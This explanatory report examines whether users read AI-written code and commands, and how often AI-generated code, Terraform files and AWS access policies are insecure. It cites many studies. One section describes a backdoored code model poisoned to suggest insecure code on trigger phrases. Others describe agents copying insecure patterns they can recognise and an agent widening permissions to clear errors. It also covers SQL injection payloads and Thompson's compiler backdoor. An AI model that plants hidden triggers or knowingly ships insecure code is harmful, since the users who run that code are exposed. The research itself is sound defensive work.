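Data on approval prompts is more relevant to the shop owner's case, because users answer these prompts before the command runs. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve about 93% of permission prompts. The company published the figure while introducing a feature that replaces many of these prompts with automatic checks, so it had a reason to emphasize the high approval rate.

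Users can have a high approval rate whether or not they read the commands they approve. If 93 out of 100 proposed commands are harmless, a user who reads them all should approve 93. Someone who presses Enter as soon as a prompt appears could have the same rate. Measuring how long people take to answer and how often they approve plainly wrong commands would help to distinguish the two.

Anthropic also found that new users had full automatic approval switched on in roughly 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. In those sessions, commands run without waiting for the user, so almost nobody reads one first. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That works for a mistaken edit they can reverse, but not for files deleted with `rm -rf`. The figures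 also don't show how many of these sessions ran in a sandbox, where a bad command could do little harm.

### Do professionals keep control?

Many professionals say they are careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. They reported much the same range of checks for both, and largely the same technical reasons for abandoning a review. In Sonar's survey, 95% of developers spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. Reviewing AI code was more work than reviewing a colleague's for 38%, and less work for 27%. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers, and 58% said they needed more time to review AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*.

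Some companies also deliberately keep people involved. Libnanews reports that Uber assigns more than 70% of its change requests to agents but still sends some of the work to engineers for approval.

All of this is believable, and it rules out that professionals have stopped reviewing code, but it is less reliable as a measure of how much they review. Developers know they are supposed to review code, so they have a reason to overstate how much they do. Even if they spend more time on review in total, they may spend less on each change if there are twice as many changes. At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

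A few of the heaviest users say they have almost stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." People at AI companies have early access to the best models and may be unusually willing to rely on them, so his habits aren't typical of programmers in 2026. Other programmers may adopt these habits as the tools spread.

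### When reading isn't an option

Someone who can't program has to check software in ways other than reading the code. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe set out in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) to compare how non-programmers, novices and professional developers check software when vibe coding. They considered testing, inspecting the code, debugging, prompting the AI again and asking the AI to do the checking. Citing their work, He and colleagues say that the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap.

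People who can't read code gain little from inspecting it. They can prompt again or ask the AI to check the code, but both depend on the system that may have made the mistake. Their most independent check is to try the program out. This works well for a mortgage calculator, because they can compare its answers with the bank's, but badly for a script that deletes data, unless they think to try it on copies. A web form with a security flaw will pass every test they are likely to think of.

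In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe vibe coding a tool for analysing programs. Its results didn't display correctly, and each time they asked the AI assistant to fix the problem, it added hundreds of lines of code, including new error handlers and debugging panels, without fixing it. They finally read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between the part of the program that users see and the part that supplies its data. A non-programmer, unable to read the code, would have been stuck with a growing program that she understood less and less.

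Waseem and colleagues drew on their own prototypes, so they can't say how often vibe coders read the code they accept. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people without programming experience now run AI-written software on real data.

### Why nobody has counted chat users

Researchers can count fairly reliably how many of a project's pull requests a second person reviewed, but they can't see whether that person read the code, and they know even less about what the author did before running it. When someone copies a command from a chat window into a terminal, researchers don't even have a count of reviews.

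How often this happens is hard to measure, partly because no single company can observe the whole process. The company that runs the chatbot stores the conversation and may record a click on the copy button, but it doesn't normally know whether the user ran the command, changed it first or pasted it into an email. The user's computer may keep a list of past commands, but not where they came from. Neither the company nor the computer can record whether the user read the command before running it.

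Surveys also miss most of these people, because Sonar, New Relic and Stack Overflow recruit from the software industry. These surveys are unlikely to reach someone who asks a chatbot twice a year how to free up disk space. Even developers' casual scripts may go uncounted, since a developer may well run a ten-line script once and delete it without putting it in a pull request. Among Stack Overflow's 2026 respondents who build in-house software with AI, 74% make small scripts or automation tools, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*.

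Asking ordinary users whether they read commands would also give unclear answers. The bookkeeper might look at every line of her script, understand none of it and honestly say that she had read it. A better survey would ask people what a command they recently ran was supposed to do and which files it would affect.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they lend people a computer full of somebody else's files, ask them to free some space with a chatbot's help, and arrange for the chatbot to suggest a command that names the wrong folder. They could record how many people ran the command and how long they looked at it first. Volunteers might take more care because someone was watching, or less because the files weren't their own, so the result would be only a rough guide to what people do at home.

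## Can a careful reader tell what a program will do?

Reading code before running it helps only if the reader can work out what it will do. Anyone who knows the shell can do this for `mv *.jpg Pictures/`, but mathematicians have proved that no method works for every program.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of the tester's prediction, which would make the prediction wrong.

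In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything else a program does. His theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, and not its text. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it.

The proof works by showing that such a checker would also solve Turing's problem. Suppose a company sells a checker that always says correctly whether a script will ever delete a file. Somebody who wants to know whether a program P stops could write a script that does two things:

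1. Run P in a sandbox where it can't delete anything, and ignore its output.
2. Delete the file `old.txt`.

If P runs forever, the script never gets to step 2. The script therefore deletes a file only if P stops, and the checker's verdict on the script would reveal whether P stops. Since no program can do that for every P, the checker can't exist. Rice's proof deals with outputs instead of deleted files but takes the same route, putting a program with the behaviour in question at step 2. (If a program that runs forever without any output already has that behaviour, step 2 needs a program that lacks it.)

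Sometimes no reader can tell what a script will do, even if it is very short. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A ten-line script could check the even numbers in order and delete the user's home folder if it found a counterexample. A programmer could understand every line within a minute, but nobody knows whether the script would ever delete anything.

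The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible. People can also settle the question for particular programs, as with the `mv` command. And programmers can write code that is easy to check, for instance by making every loop run a fixed number of times so the program must stop, or by supplying a formal proof with the code. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and someone could in principle check every state. But this is impractical, because even a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

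A programmer could see from the code of the bookkeeper's script that it reads every date the same way, so these limits don't prevent that check. The theorem matters more to anyone hoping for a tool that can certify any program an AI system writes.

### Thompson's compiler

A reader who understands every line of a program may still not know what the computer will run, because it often runs a compiler's translation instead. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how someone could use a compiler to hide a back door:

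1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds an extra password known only to the attacker.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker makes another change. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both changes from the source.

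The source code of both programs is now clean, but programmers normally use the old compiler to compile the new one, so each new compiler inherits the back door. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutinizing source code protects against this.

David Wheeler later worked out a defence. A suspicious programmer translates the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. This works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, though very few users would go to the trouble. Thompson's argument applies equally to code that people write. Someone who reads a generated Python script relies on the software that runs Python, just as they would with a colleague's script.

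### Less secure and more confident

Visible flaws are a more common problem than hidden ones. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. All of them could use the internet.

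One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. Of the participants with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it. One participant asked the assistant to refuse files outside the folder, received a function that checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and accepted it. The check looks right, but it allows `/safedir/../taxes`, which leads outside the folder because `..` in a path means "go up one folder".

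On a database task, 36% of people with an AI assistant wrote code that would let a visitor insert their own database commands, compared with 7% of people without one. Results on the only C task were mixed, which fits an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues. That experiment found only 10% more security bugs when people used an assistant to write C, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

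Perry and colleagues say in their summary that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Some of their single-task comparisons support this. But when they combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' experience and security training, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. With only 14 people in the comparison group, the experiment suggests but doesn't establish that the assistant made people's code less secure.

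On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. People who gave insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers, although the secure group had only about four people. Among participants with the assistant, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything it had suggested.

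### A poisoned assistant

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained CodeGen 6.1B, a small code-writing model, on insecure examples so that it would suggest insecure code whenever a request contained a trigger such as "sql query". Thompson's compiler also misbehaves only on certain inputs, but here the developer could see the insecure code on screen.

Thirty professional developers from three companies took part, with an average of ten years' experience. Ten could ask the assistant for code in plain English, ten had a version that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The researchers didn't tell the developers about the tampering. The table shows what share of the developers who finished the task had each flaw in their programs.

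| Flaw | Assistant that writes code on request | Assistant that completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key in the code | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query open to inserted commands | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Address lookup open to inserted commands | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Developers who asked for code in English produced 34 of these flaws, 33 of which came directly from the assistant's suggestions. Those with the line-completing version did better partly because they started by searching the web and copying code they found instead of using the assistant. Security specialists wrote no safer code overall, and none of the eight who had an assistant used a secure key.

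The developers without an assistant weren't necessarily careful readers either. Eight of them wrote a safe address lookup, but only because they left a setting at its default. Nearly all the developers in this group wrote an unsafe database query. Oh and colleagues also had no group with an untampered assistant, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the tampering and how much from having an assistant at all.

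Both experiments used models far weaker than the assistants of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either with a current model. Newer assistants may well make fewer of these mistakes, but that doesn't mean users have become better at noticing the ones that remain.

### Reviewing a finished change

More recent studies look at how people judge finished code. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written made no clear difference.

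Labelling code as AI-generated can change how people read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

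There is some evidence that labelling code as machine-generated helps its readers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 participants couldn't reliably recognise machine-generated code. Those who knew where the code came from checked more and repaired it better.

Reviewers may also become less critical with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as Copilot and Devin in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

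Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more and wrote less over the year. They think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust does. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved during that time, and they had no measure of code quality. One would also expect fewer comments if there was less to criticise, so the data do not show that reviewers missed more flaws.

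### 535,496 lines in 11 days

All of these experiments used code short enough to read in one sitting. By contrast, a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days under one supervising engineer, according to reports in July 2026. (A port adapts a program to another system or rewrites it in another language.)

At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read 535,496 lines of code, or more than 33 working weeks of 40 hours. To finish in 11 eight-hour days, that person would have to read about 6,100 lines an hour, or roughly 100 a minute. At 400 lines an hour, finishing in 11 days would take 16 people reading full time.

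Research on code inspection suggests that 400 lines an hour is fairly fast. In a 2006 study of reviews at Cisco, Smart Bear, which sells review software, recommended reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 90 minutes at a time. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) recommended 200 or fewer, and reviewers in their data who worked at that speed found a little over half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, the Bun port would take nearly 2,700 hours to read, and the reader would probably still miss many mistakes.

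Besides reading a port, developers can check it by running the same tests on it and on the original program, which shows what the port should do. A supervising engineer can also concentrate on the riskiest parts. Someone who vibe-codes a new application has no original to compare it with.

### Not looking, not seeing and accepting anyway

Some people don't read the code at all. Most of the AI-generated pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined received no review. In the poisoned-assistant experiment, four of the ten developers who could ask for code in English had little confidence that they understood it. They pasted it in, checked that the output was right and submitted it. A company can address this by generating less code at a time or requiring a reviewer to explain each change.

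Other readers look but can't see the flaw. The participant who accepted the `/safedir` check had asked for the right thing and received code that seemed to do it. Rereading the code wouldn't have helped someone who didn't know what `..` can do in a path. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 51% said that problems in plausible-looking code were difficult to spot. Sometimes the flaw isn't in the code, as with the shop owner's `find` command, which doesn't include the name `payments.log`.

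Other readers see the problem and accept the code anyway. One of the security specialists in the poisoned-assistant experiment tried to replace the assistant's fixed encryption key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran short of time and used the fixed key. Accepting a known flaw can be reasonable, as it may have been for the developers who told Verdi and colleagues that their vulnerable software would never be online. Readers may also approve code they have doubts about. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 44% of practitioners said they would block an AI-written change if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

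A company that tells its reviewers to slow down may help those who were skimming, but not those who don't recognise the flaw or have already decided to accept it.

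## How often does AI-written application code contain security flaws?

Estimates of how many AI-written applications have vulnerabilities vary widely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that at least 11% of 2,500 websites GPT-4 wrote in PHP, a common web language, had vulnerabilities that someone could exploit. In an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that people had put online, the figure was 91%. Differences in the applications and in how researchers looked for flaws probably each explain part of the gap.

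### A lookup that works and leaks

Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws. One task in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) asks a model to complete a short Python function. Somebody types in an ID number, and the function should fetch that user's record from a database. A model could build the query like this:

`"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id`

The plus sign joins whatever the person typed to the end of the query. If they type `7`, the database returns the record of user 7. If they type `7 OR 1=1`, the database receives `SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 7 OR 1=1`. Since 1 always equals 1, every record meets the condition, and the database returns the whole table. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the query.

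A parameterised query prevents it:

`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))`

The database now compares the entire text `7 OR 1=1` with each ID, finds no match and returns nothing. Both versions give the same answer for `7`, so someone who tries the program with ordinary ID numbers can't tell them apart.

The second version may still be unsafe. If the function is on a public website, anyone can read user 8's record by typing `8`, unless some other code checks who is asking. A detector that looks only for SQL injection would not flag this problem.

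### Turning flaws into a rate

To get a flaw rate, researchers give a model a set of tasks like this one, run a detector on each answer and count how many pass.

Some researchers look for flaws with a static scanner, which checks code against rules without running it. Scanners raise some false alarms and miss flaws that match no rule. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that, for one set of programs written by GitHub Copilot, the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18%, while people who inspected the code found it in 74%. Other researchers run the program and attack it, for instance by entering `7 OR 1=1` and checking whether it returns other people's records. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

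Researchers also have to decide how to score code that doesn't work. A function that never contacts the database can't leak anything from it, so a model could get a perfect security score by writing nothing useful. Veracode passed any code that compiled and that its scanner didn't flag. It didn't test whether the code did its job, though a manual check of a small sample suggested that safe but useless answers were extremely rare. In stricter studies, code passes only if it both works and resists attack.

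### From Copilot to GPT-5.5

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who tested Copilot in 2021 on 89 scenarios built around especially dangerous types of weakness. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that about 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues had picked situations where a mistake was likely, so this is not the flaw rate of AI code in general, though people often quote it that way. The 2026 paper also cites a later study by Fu and colleagues of Copilot snippets in public GitHub projects, which detected weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones.

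Veracode's 80 tasks are also deliberately risky. They cover four types of flaw in four programming languages, and in each, the model fills in part of one function. The instructions never mention security. In July 2025, the average pass rate for more than 100 models was 55%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average at 56% a year later. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 new models, at 68%.

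The averages don't show the very large differences between types of flaw. The table's 2026 figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Passed, 2025 | Passed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break the protection on stored or transmitted data | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | Insert commands into a database query | 80% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another visitor's browser | 14% | 15% |
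| Log injection | Write false entries in a program's log | 12% | 12% |

If Veracode had tested only the first two, it would have reported that AI code is usually safe. With only the last two, it would have reported that AI code is nearly always unsafe. (The four rates for 2026 average about 49%, so the overall 56% presumably weights models or tasks differently.)

The two low scores are partly due to the design of the test. A parameterised query is always a good choice, whoever supplies the ID, but to prevent cross-site scripting, a programmer has to know which text came from a visitor and neutralise it. Veracode concedes that its tasks don't show the model enough code to work this out. A human programmer who saw only that function would have the same difficulty, although a cautious one might neutralise everything. Coding agents can look through the rest of a project, but Veracode tested models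 without such tools.

Security has stalled on average, as Veracode concludes, but some models have improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 49% and 50% in October 2025, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also reports that the best score fell from 72% to 68%, but the two scores belong to different models and differ by only about three answers on 80 tasks.

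A more basic objection is that a scanner's warning doesn't prove an attack would succeed, since the flagged line may be somewhere no outsider can reach. But tests with real attacks haven't shown the code to be much safer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that in BaxBench, a set of tasks for writing the server side of web applications, attacks succeeded against around half of the AI-written programs that otherwise worked.

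### Features that programmers first got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on larger jobs. They built their benchmark, SusVibes, first released in December 2025, as follows:

1. They looked for changes in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix and removed the feature that contained the flaw.
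3. They asked an agent to write the feature again from a description of what it should do.
4. They ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked and another to see whether it was secure.

The benchmark has 186 such tasks. Zhao and colleagues tried four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) in three agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in an agent called SWE-agent produced working code most often, on 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8%. The same result can therefore appear in a headline as "12% secure", counting all the tasks, or "79% insecure", counting only the code that worked.

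The feature descriptions didn't mention security, but the agents received a general reminder to consider it. Telling Claude exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised its share of working, secure solutions to only 15.1%.

Some of these flaws are subtle. One task, taken from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, asked for a function that checks passwords. The agent's version worked but returned immediately for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. That would help with phishing but wouldn't by itself let anyone log in.

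Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where a human programmer's version had turned out to be vulnerable, so the human score on the security tests is zero by design. The results therefore don't show that agents are worse than people. An agent whose working code passes even a fifth of the security tests has avoided mistakes that people made. Because of this selection, the tasks are also probably harder to do securely than ordinary programming, so 79% is a poor estimate of how often everyday AI code is insecure.

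### Models released since the summer

On similar tasks, the newest models are better at writing code that works, but not obviously better at writing secure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models on 450 tasks in seven languages. They derived the tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones. The instructions never mentioned security, and a flaw counted only if an attack on the running program succeeded.

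The models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the other models ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Agents that took more steps didn't write more secure code. They almost never prevented flaws that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see what.

Wu and colleagues started from a collection of security tests, some of which examined the program's text instead of running it, so a solution could pass by including the right comments. Security experts rewrote those tests with an AI model's help. To check the tests, the team pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which a computer ignores, and kept only tests that this program failed.

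In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. They built 20 pairs of tasks from projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. The two tasks in each pair asked for the same code and differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

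Every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure, and the share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35 percentage points. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so they often copied insecure patterns that they could recognise. In a separate test with small web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of working, secure programs by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours.

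A model's flaw rate therefore varies from project to project. This may also have lowered the scores in the two benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities, since their agents worked on versions of the projects from before the fix, and nearby code may still have contained similar mistakes.

### The audit of 200 applications

Benchmarks can't show what people actually publish. A survey of vibe coding by Jha and colleagues cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications. That audit is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), so the survey and the audit count as one piece of evidence.

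Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for projects made with Claude Code or with Lovable, a service for building apps by conversation. They kept those in which AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the code. Nearly all were web applications, and the researchers picked 200 at random from the 984 that were online. The people who made these applications used various models and wrote their own instructions, most of which were not saved in the project files, so nobody knows how many asked for secure code.

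Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging duplicates and discarding flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125. An AI agent then looked for a route an attacker could take and tried harmless probes on the live sites, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers checked each remaining case and kept it only if both judged it exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 applications, 91% of those audited. A typical vulnerable application had six.

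One log-in page looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking the password. A comment in the code read that password verification should come later, and "For now, just log them in." The most common flaw, found in 64% of the applications, was a missing or incomplete check on who may see or change something, such as a lookup that shows user 8's record to anyone.

This is better evidence of exposure than a scanner's warnings, but a program with thousands of lines needs only one vulnerability to be counted. Deng and colleagues rated 66% of the flaws high or critical in severity. The total also includes 64 failures in security logging, which make a break-in harder to notice but wouldn't normally cause one.

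Deng and colleagues recreated the situations behind 70 of the vulnerabilities to see whether newer models would repeat the mistakes. Given a short request that didn't mention security, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 26% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did no better. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut Terra's rate to 11%, although this didn't tell the model what to avoid. A more detailed technical request raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally.

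The 26% doesn't show that Terra is much safer than the original models. The researchers had started from cases that went wrong, and agents given the same request sometimes wrote secure code and sometimes didn't, so even the original models might have avoided many of these flaws on a second try.

### How often do people make the same mistakes?

These rates don't show whether AI has made software less secure, because human programmers also write vulnerable code. In Acar and colleagues' Android experiment, participants had no AI assistants, and a third of their working solutions were insecure. Their tasks differed from the ones above, so the rates aren't comparable.

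Few researchers have directly compared the security of AI-written and human-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies typically have no matching human-written code and that the direct comparisons remain narrow. Deng and colleagues list industry figures in which 3.74% of applications had the access flaw that affected 64% of those they audited, but they warn against comparing the two figures because the methods differ so much. A fair baseline would need the same audit of similar small applications written by people.

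Asare and colleagues came closer by testing Copilot in situations where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities in C or C++ code. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than it wrote the corrected version, but less consistently than a human would. As with SusVibes, though, the study included only cases where the human developers had introduced a vulnerability. Perry and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same tasks to people with and without an assistant, but their overall result was inconclusive.

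Counting vulnerabilities in real projects doesn't show how often AI-written code is flawed either. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to humans. If people also wrote more than 75% of the code, their code could have been as safe as the AI's, or safer.

The right comparison also depends on who would otherwise have written the program. A company choosing between an agent and its own developers needs to know the developers' flaw rate. Someone who can't program might otherwise have kept her customer records in a spreadsheet on her own computer. If she has an AI build a website for them instead, the site's vulnerabilities could expose records that strangers couldn't reach before, even if a professional would have made the same mistakes.

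## What happens when the answer is a cloud configuration or an access policy?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out computers, databases and storage, and their customers choose settings that control who can reach these resources. A misconfiguration is a valid setting that leaves a system exposed or broken. If a firewall setting admits the whole internet, for example, an attacker only has to connect. That makes it simpler to exploit than a lookup with an SQL injection flaw, which leaks other people's records only when somebody types an attack into it.

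### From a file to a running database

Suppose the shop owner wants to move his customer records to a database at AWS and asks an assistant to set one up that he can reach from home. The assistant replies with a file for Terraform, a widely used tool for infrastructure as code. The file describes what should exist, and Terraform works out how to create it:

1. **Write.** The file declares two resources, a database and a firewall rule. The rule contains the line `cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]`, which states the addresses that may connect.
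2. **Validate.** The command `terraform validate` checks that the file is well formed and that its settings have names and values of the right kind.
3. **Plan.** `terraform plan` compares the file with what already exists in the owner's account and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.
4. **Apply.** `terraform apply` shows the plan again, waits for the owner to type "yes" and sends the requests to AWS. Some minutes later the database is running.

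The range `0.0.0.0/0` covers every ordinary (IPv4) internet address. The owner needed only a single address, such as `203.0.113.7/32`. Both ranges pass validation, the plan displays either one without a warning, and he can connect from home with both. But the wider range also lets strangers try to guess the password.

The assistant didn't know the owner's address, so it couldn't have written the narrow rule without asking. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) point out that many configuration weaknesses can't be fixed without more information from the user. Their example is a script that creates a database account with the password `1234`. To write a safe version, a model would have to know where the user keeps passwords.

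Shaw (2026) stresses in *Compared to What?* that a bad setting in such a file is exposed "exactly as written". It also keeps admitting every connection from anywhere until somebody changes it. If the owner closes the firewall on AWS's website but doesn't change the file, the next `terraform apply` will propose reopening it, because the file still specifies an open firewall.

### One stolen key, two policies

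An access policy is a file that defines who may do what to which cloud resource. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) lists four main parts of an AWS policy: the principal (the person or program that receives the permission), the actions, the resources, and whether the policy allows or denies those actions.

The shop's website displays product photos from `shop-photos`, a bucket (a named container for files) in AWS's storage service, S3. The owner keeps invoices and backups in two other buckets. The website identifies itself to AWS with an access key, a pair of codes that works much like a username and password. An assistant could give the website either of these policies:

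- The broad policy allows the action `s3:*` on the resource `*`. A star matches anything, so the website may do everything S3 offers to every bucket in the account.
- The narrow policy allows `s3:GetObject` on `arn:aws:s3:::shop-photos/*`. The website may read files from that one bucket and do nothing else.

The website works equally well with both until someone steals the key, perhaps through a malicious package like the one that harvested Bitcoin wallets. The table assumes no other rule blocks the thief.

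| What a thief could do with the key | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Download product photos | Yes | Yes, knowing the file names |
| Download customers' invoices | Yes | No |
| Replace files with altered ones | Yes | No |
| Delete everything, including the backups | Yes | No |
| Open the invoices to the public | Yes | No |
| Start servers at the owner's expense | No | No |

Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 106 actions under `s3:*`, and the website needs only one of them. The broad policy covers only storage, but if its action were `*` by itself, the thief could use every service in the account, including the servers in the last row.

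A policy that is too narrow causes an error as soon as the website needs the missing permission, and the owner will ask for a fix. Someone who judges a configuration by whether it works won't notice a policy that is too broad, because it never causes an error. An agent that keeps editing a policy until the error disappears may well end up with a wildcard (`*`) that grants too much access.

### How much access developers grant

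Developers also grant too much access. Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 serverless applications from public GitHub projects. A serverless application is made of small functions that the cloud provider runs when something calls them. The researchers' tool, PrivLess, reads the code to find every request a function makes to AWS, works out which permissions those requests need and compares them with those the policy grants.

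It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed between one and two. Wildcards (`*`) account for much of that average, since applications that used them had a ratio of excess permissions 274 times higher than those that didn't. Nearly a fifth of the applications had unnecessary permissions that could help an intruder gain more access.

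Access policies without wildcards (*) can also be too broad. One task-management application had five functions that shared six permissions on a database table, though each function needed only one. As a result, the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

The figures are an imperfect baseline for human work. PrivLess doesn't run the code, so it may miss some permissions a function needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected the projects in October 2025, so AI may have written some of the policies.

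They are also hard to compare with what models write. The benchmarks of generated cloud configurations treat access policies as one part of larger files. In Shaw's benchmark, for instance, scanners raised 2,849 warnings about identity and access, the most in any named category after networking, which had 4,554. Models do seem to write questionable policies, but the number of warnings doesn't show how many permissions each program needed. To compare them directly, researchers could have a model and a developer each write a policy for the same function, then count the unnecessary permissions in each.

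### The same scanners on models and people

Shaw compared models with people on cloud configurations in general. The study tested nine models, some at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of twelve versions. Each version attempted 100 tasks, and together they produced 1,196 files, most of them for Terraform. Shaw ran three static scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, on these files and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

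The measure was density, the number of warnings divided by the number of resources in the file. Density falls as files grow, whoever writes them. The human-written templates averaged 4.5 warnings per resource in files with one resource and 1.1 in files with 20 or more, so Shaw compared files of similar size.

| Resources in the file | Models' density compared with people's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
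| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| More than 20 | 1.4 times (could be chance) |

Across all sizes, every configuration had 3.2 to 3.9 times the human density. Shaw concludes that switching to another model would make little difference. The gap was largest in the shortest files, which Shaw thinks people are least likely to review carefully.

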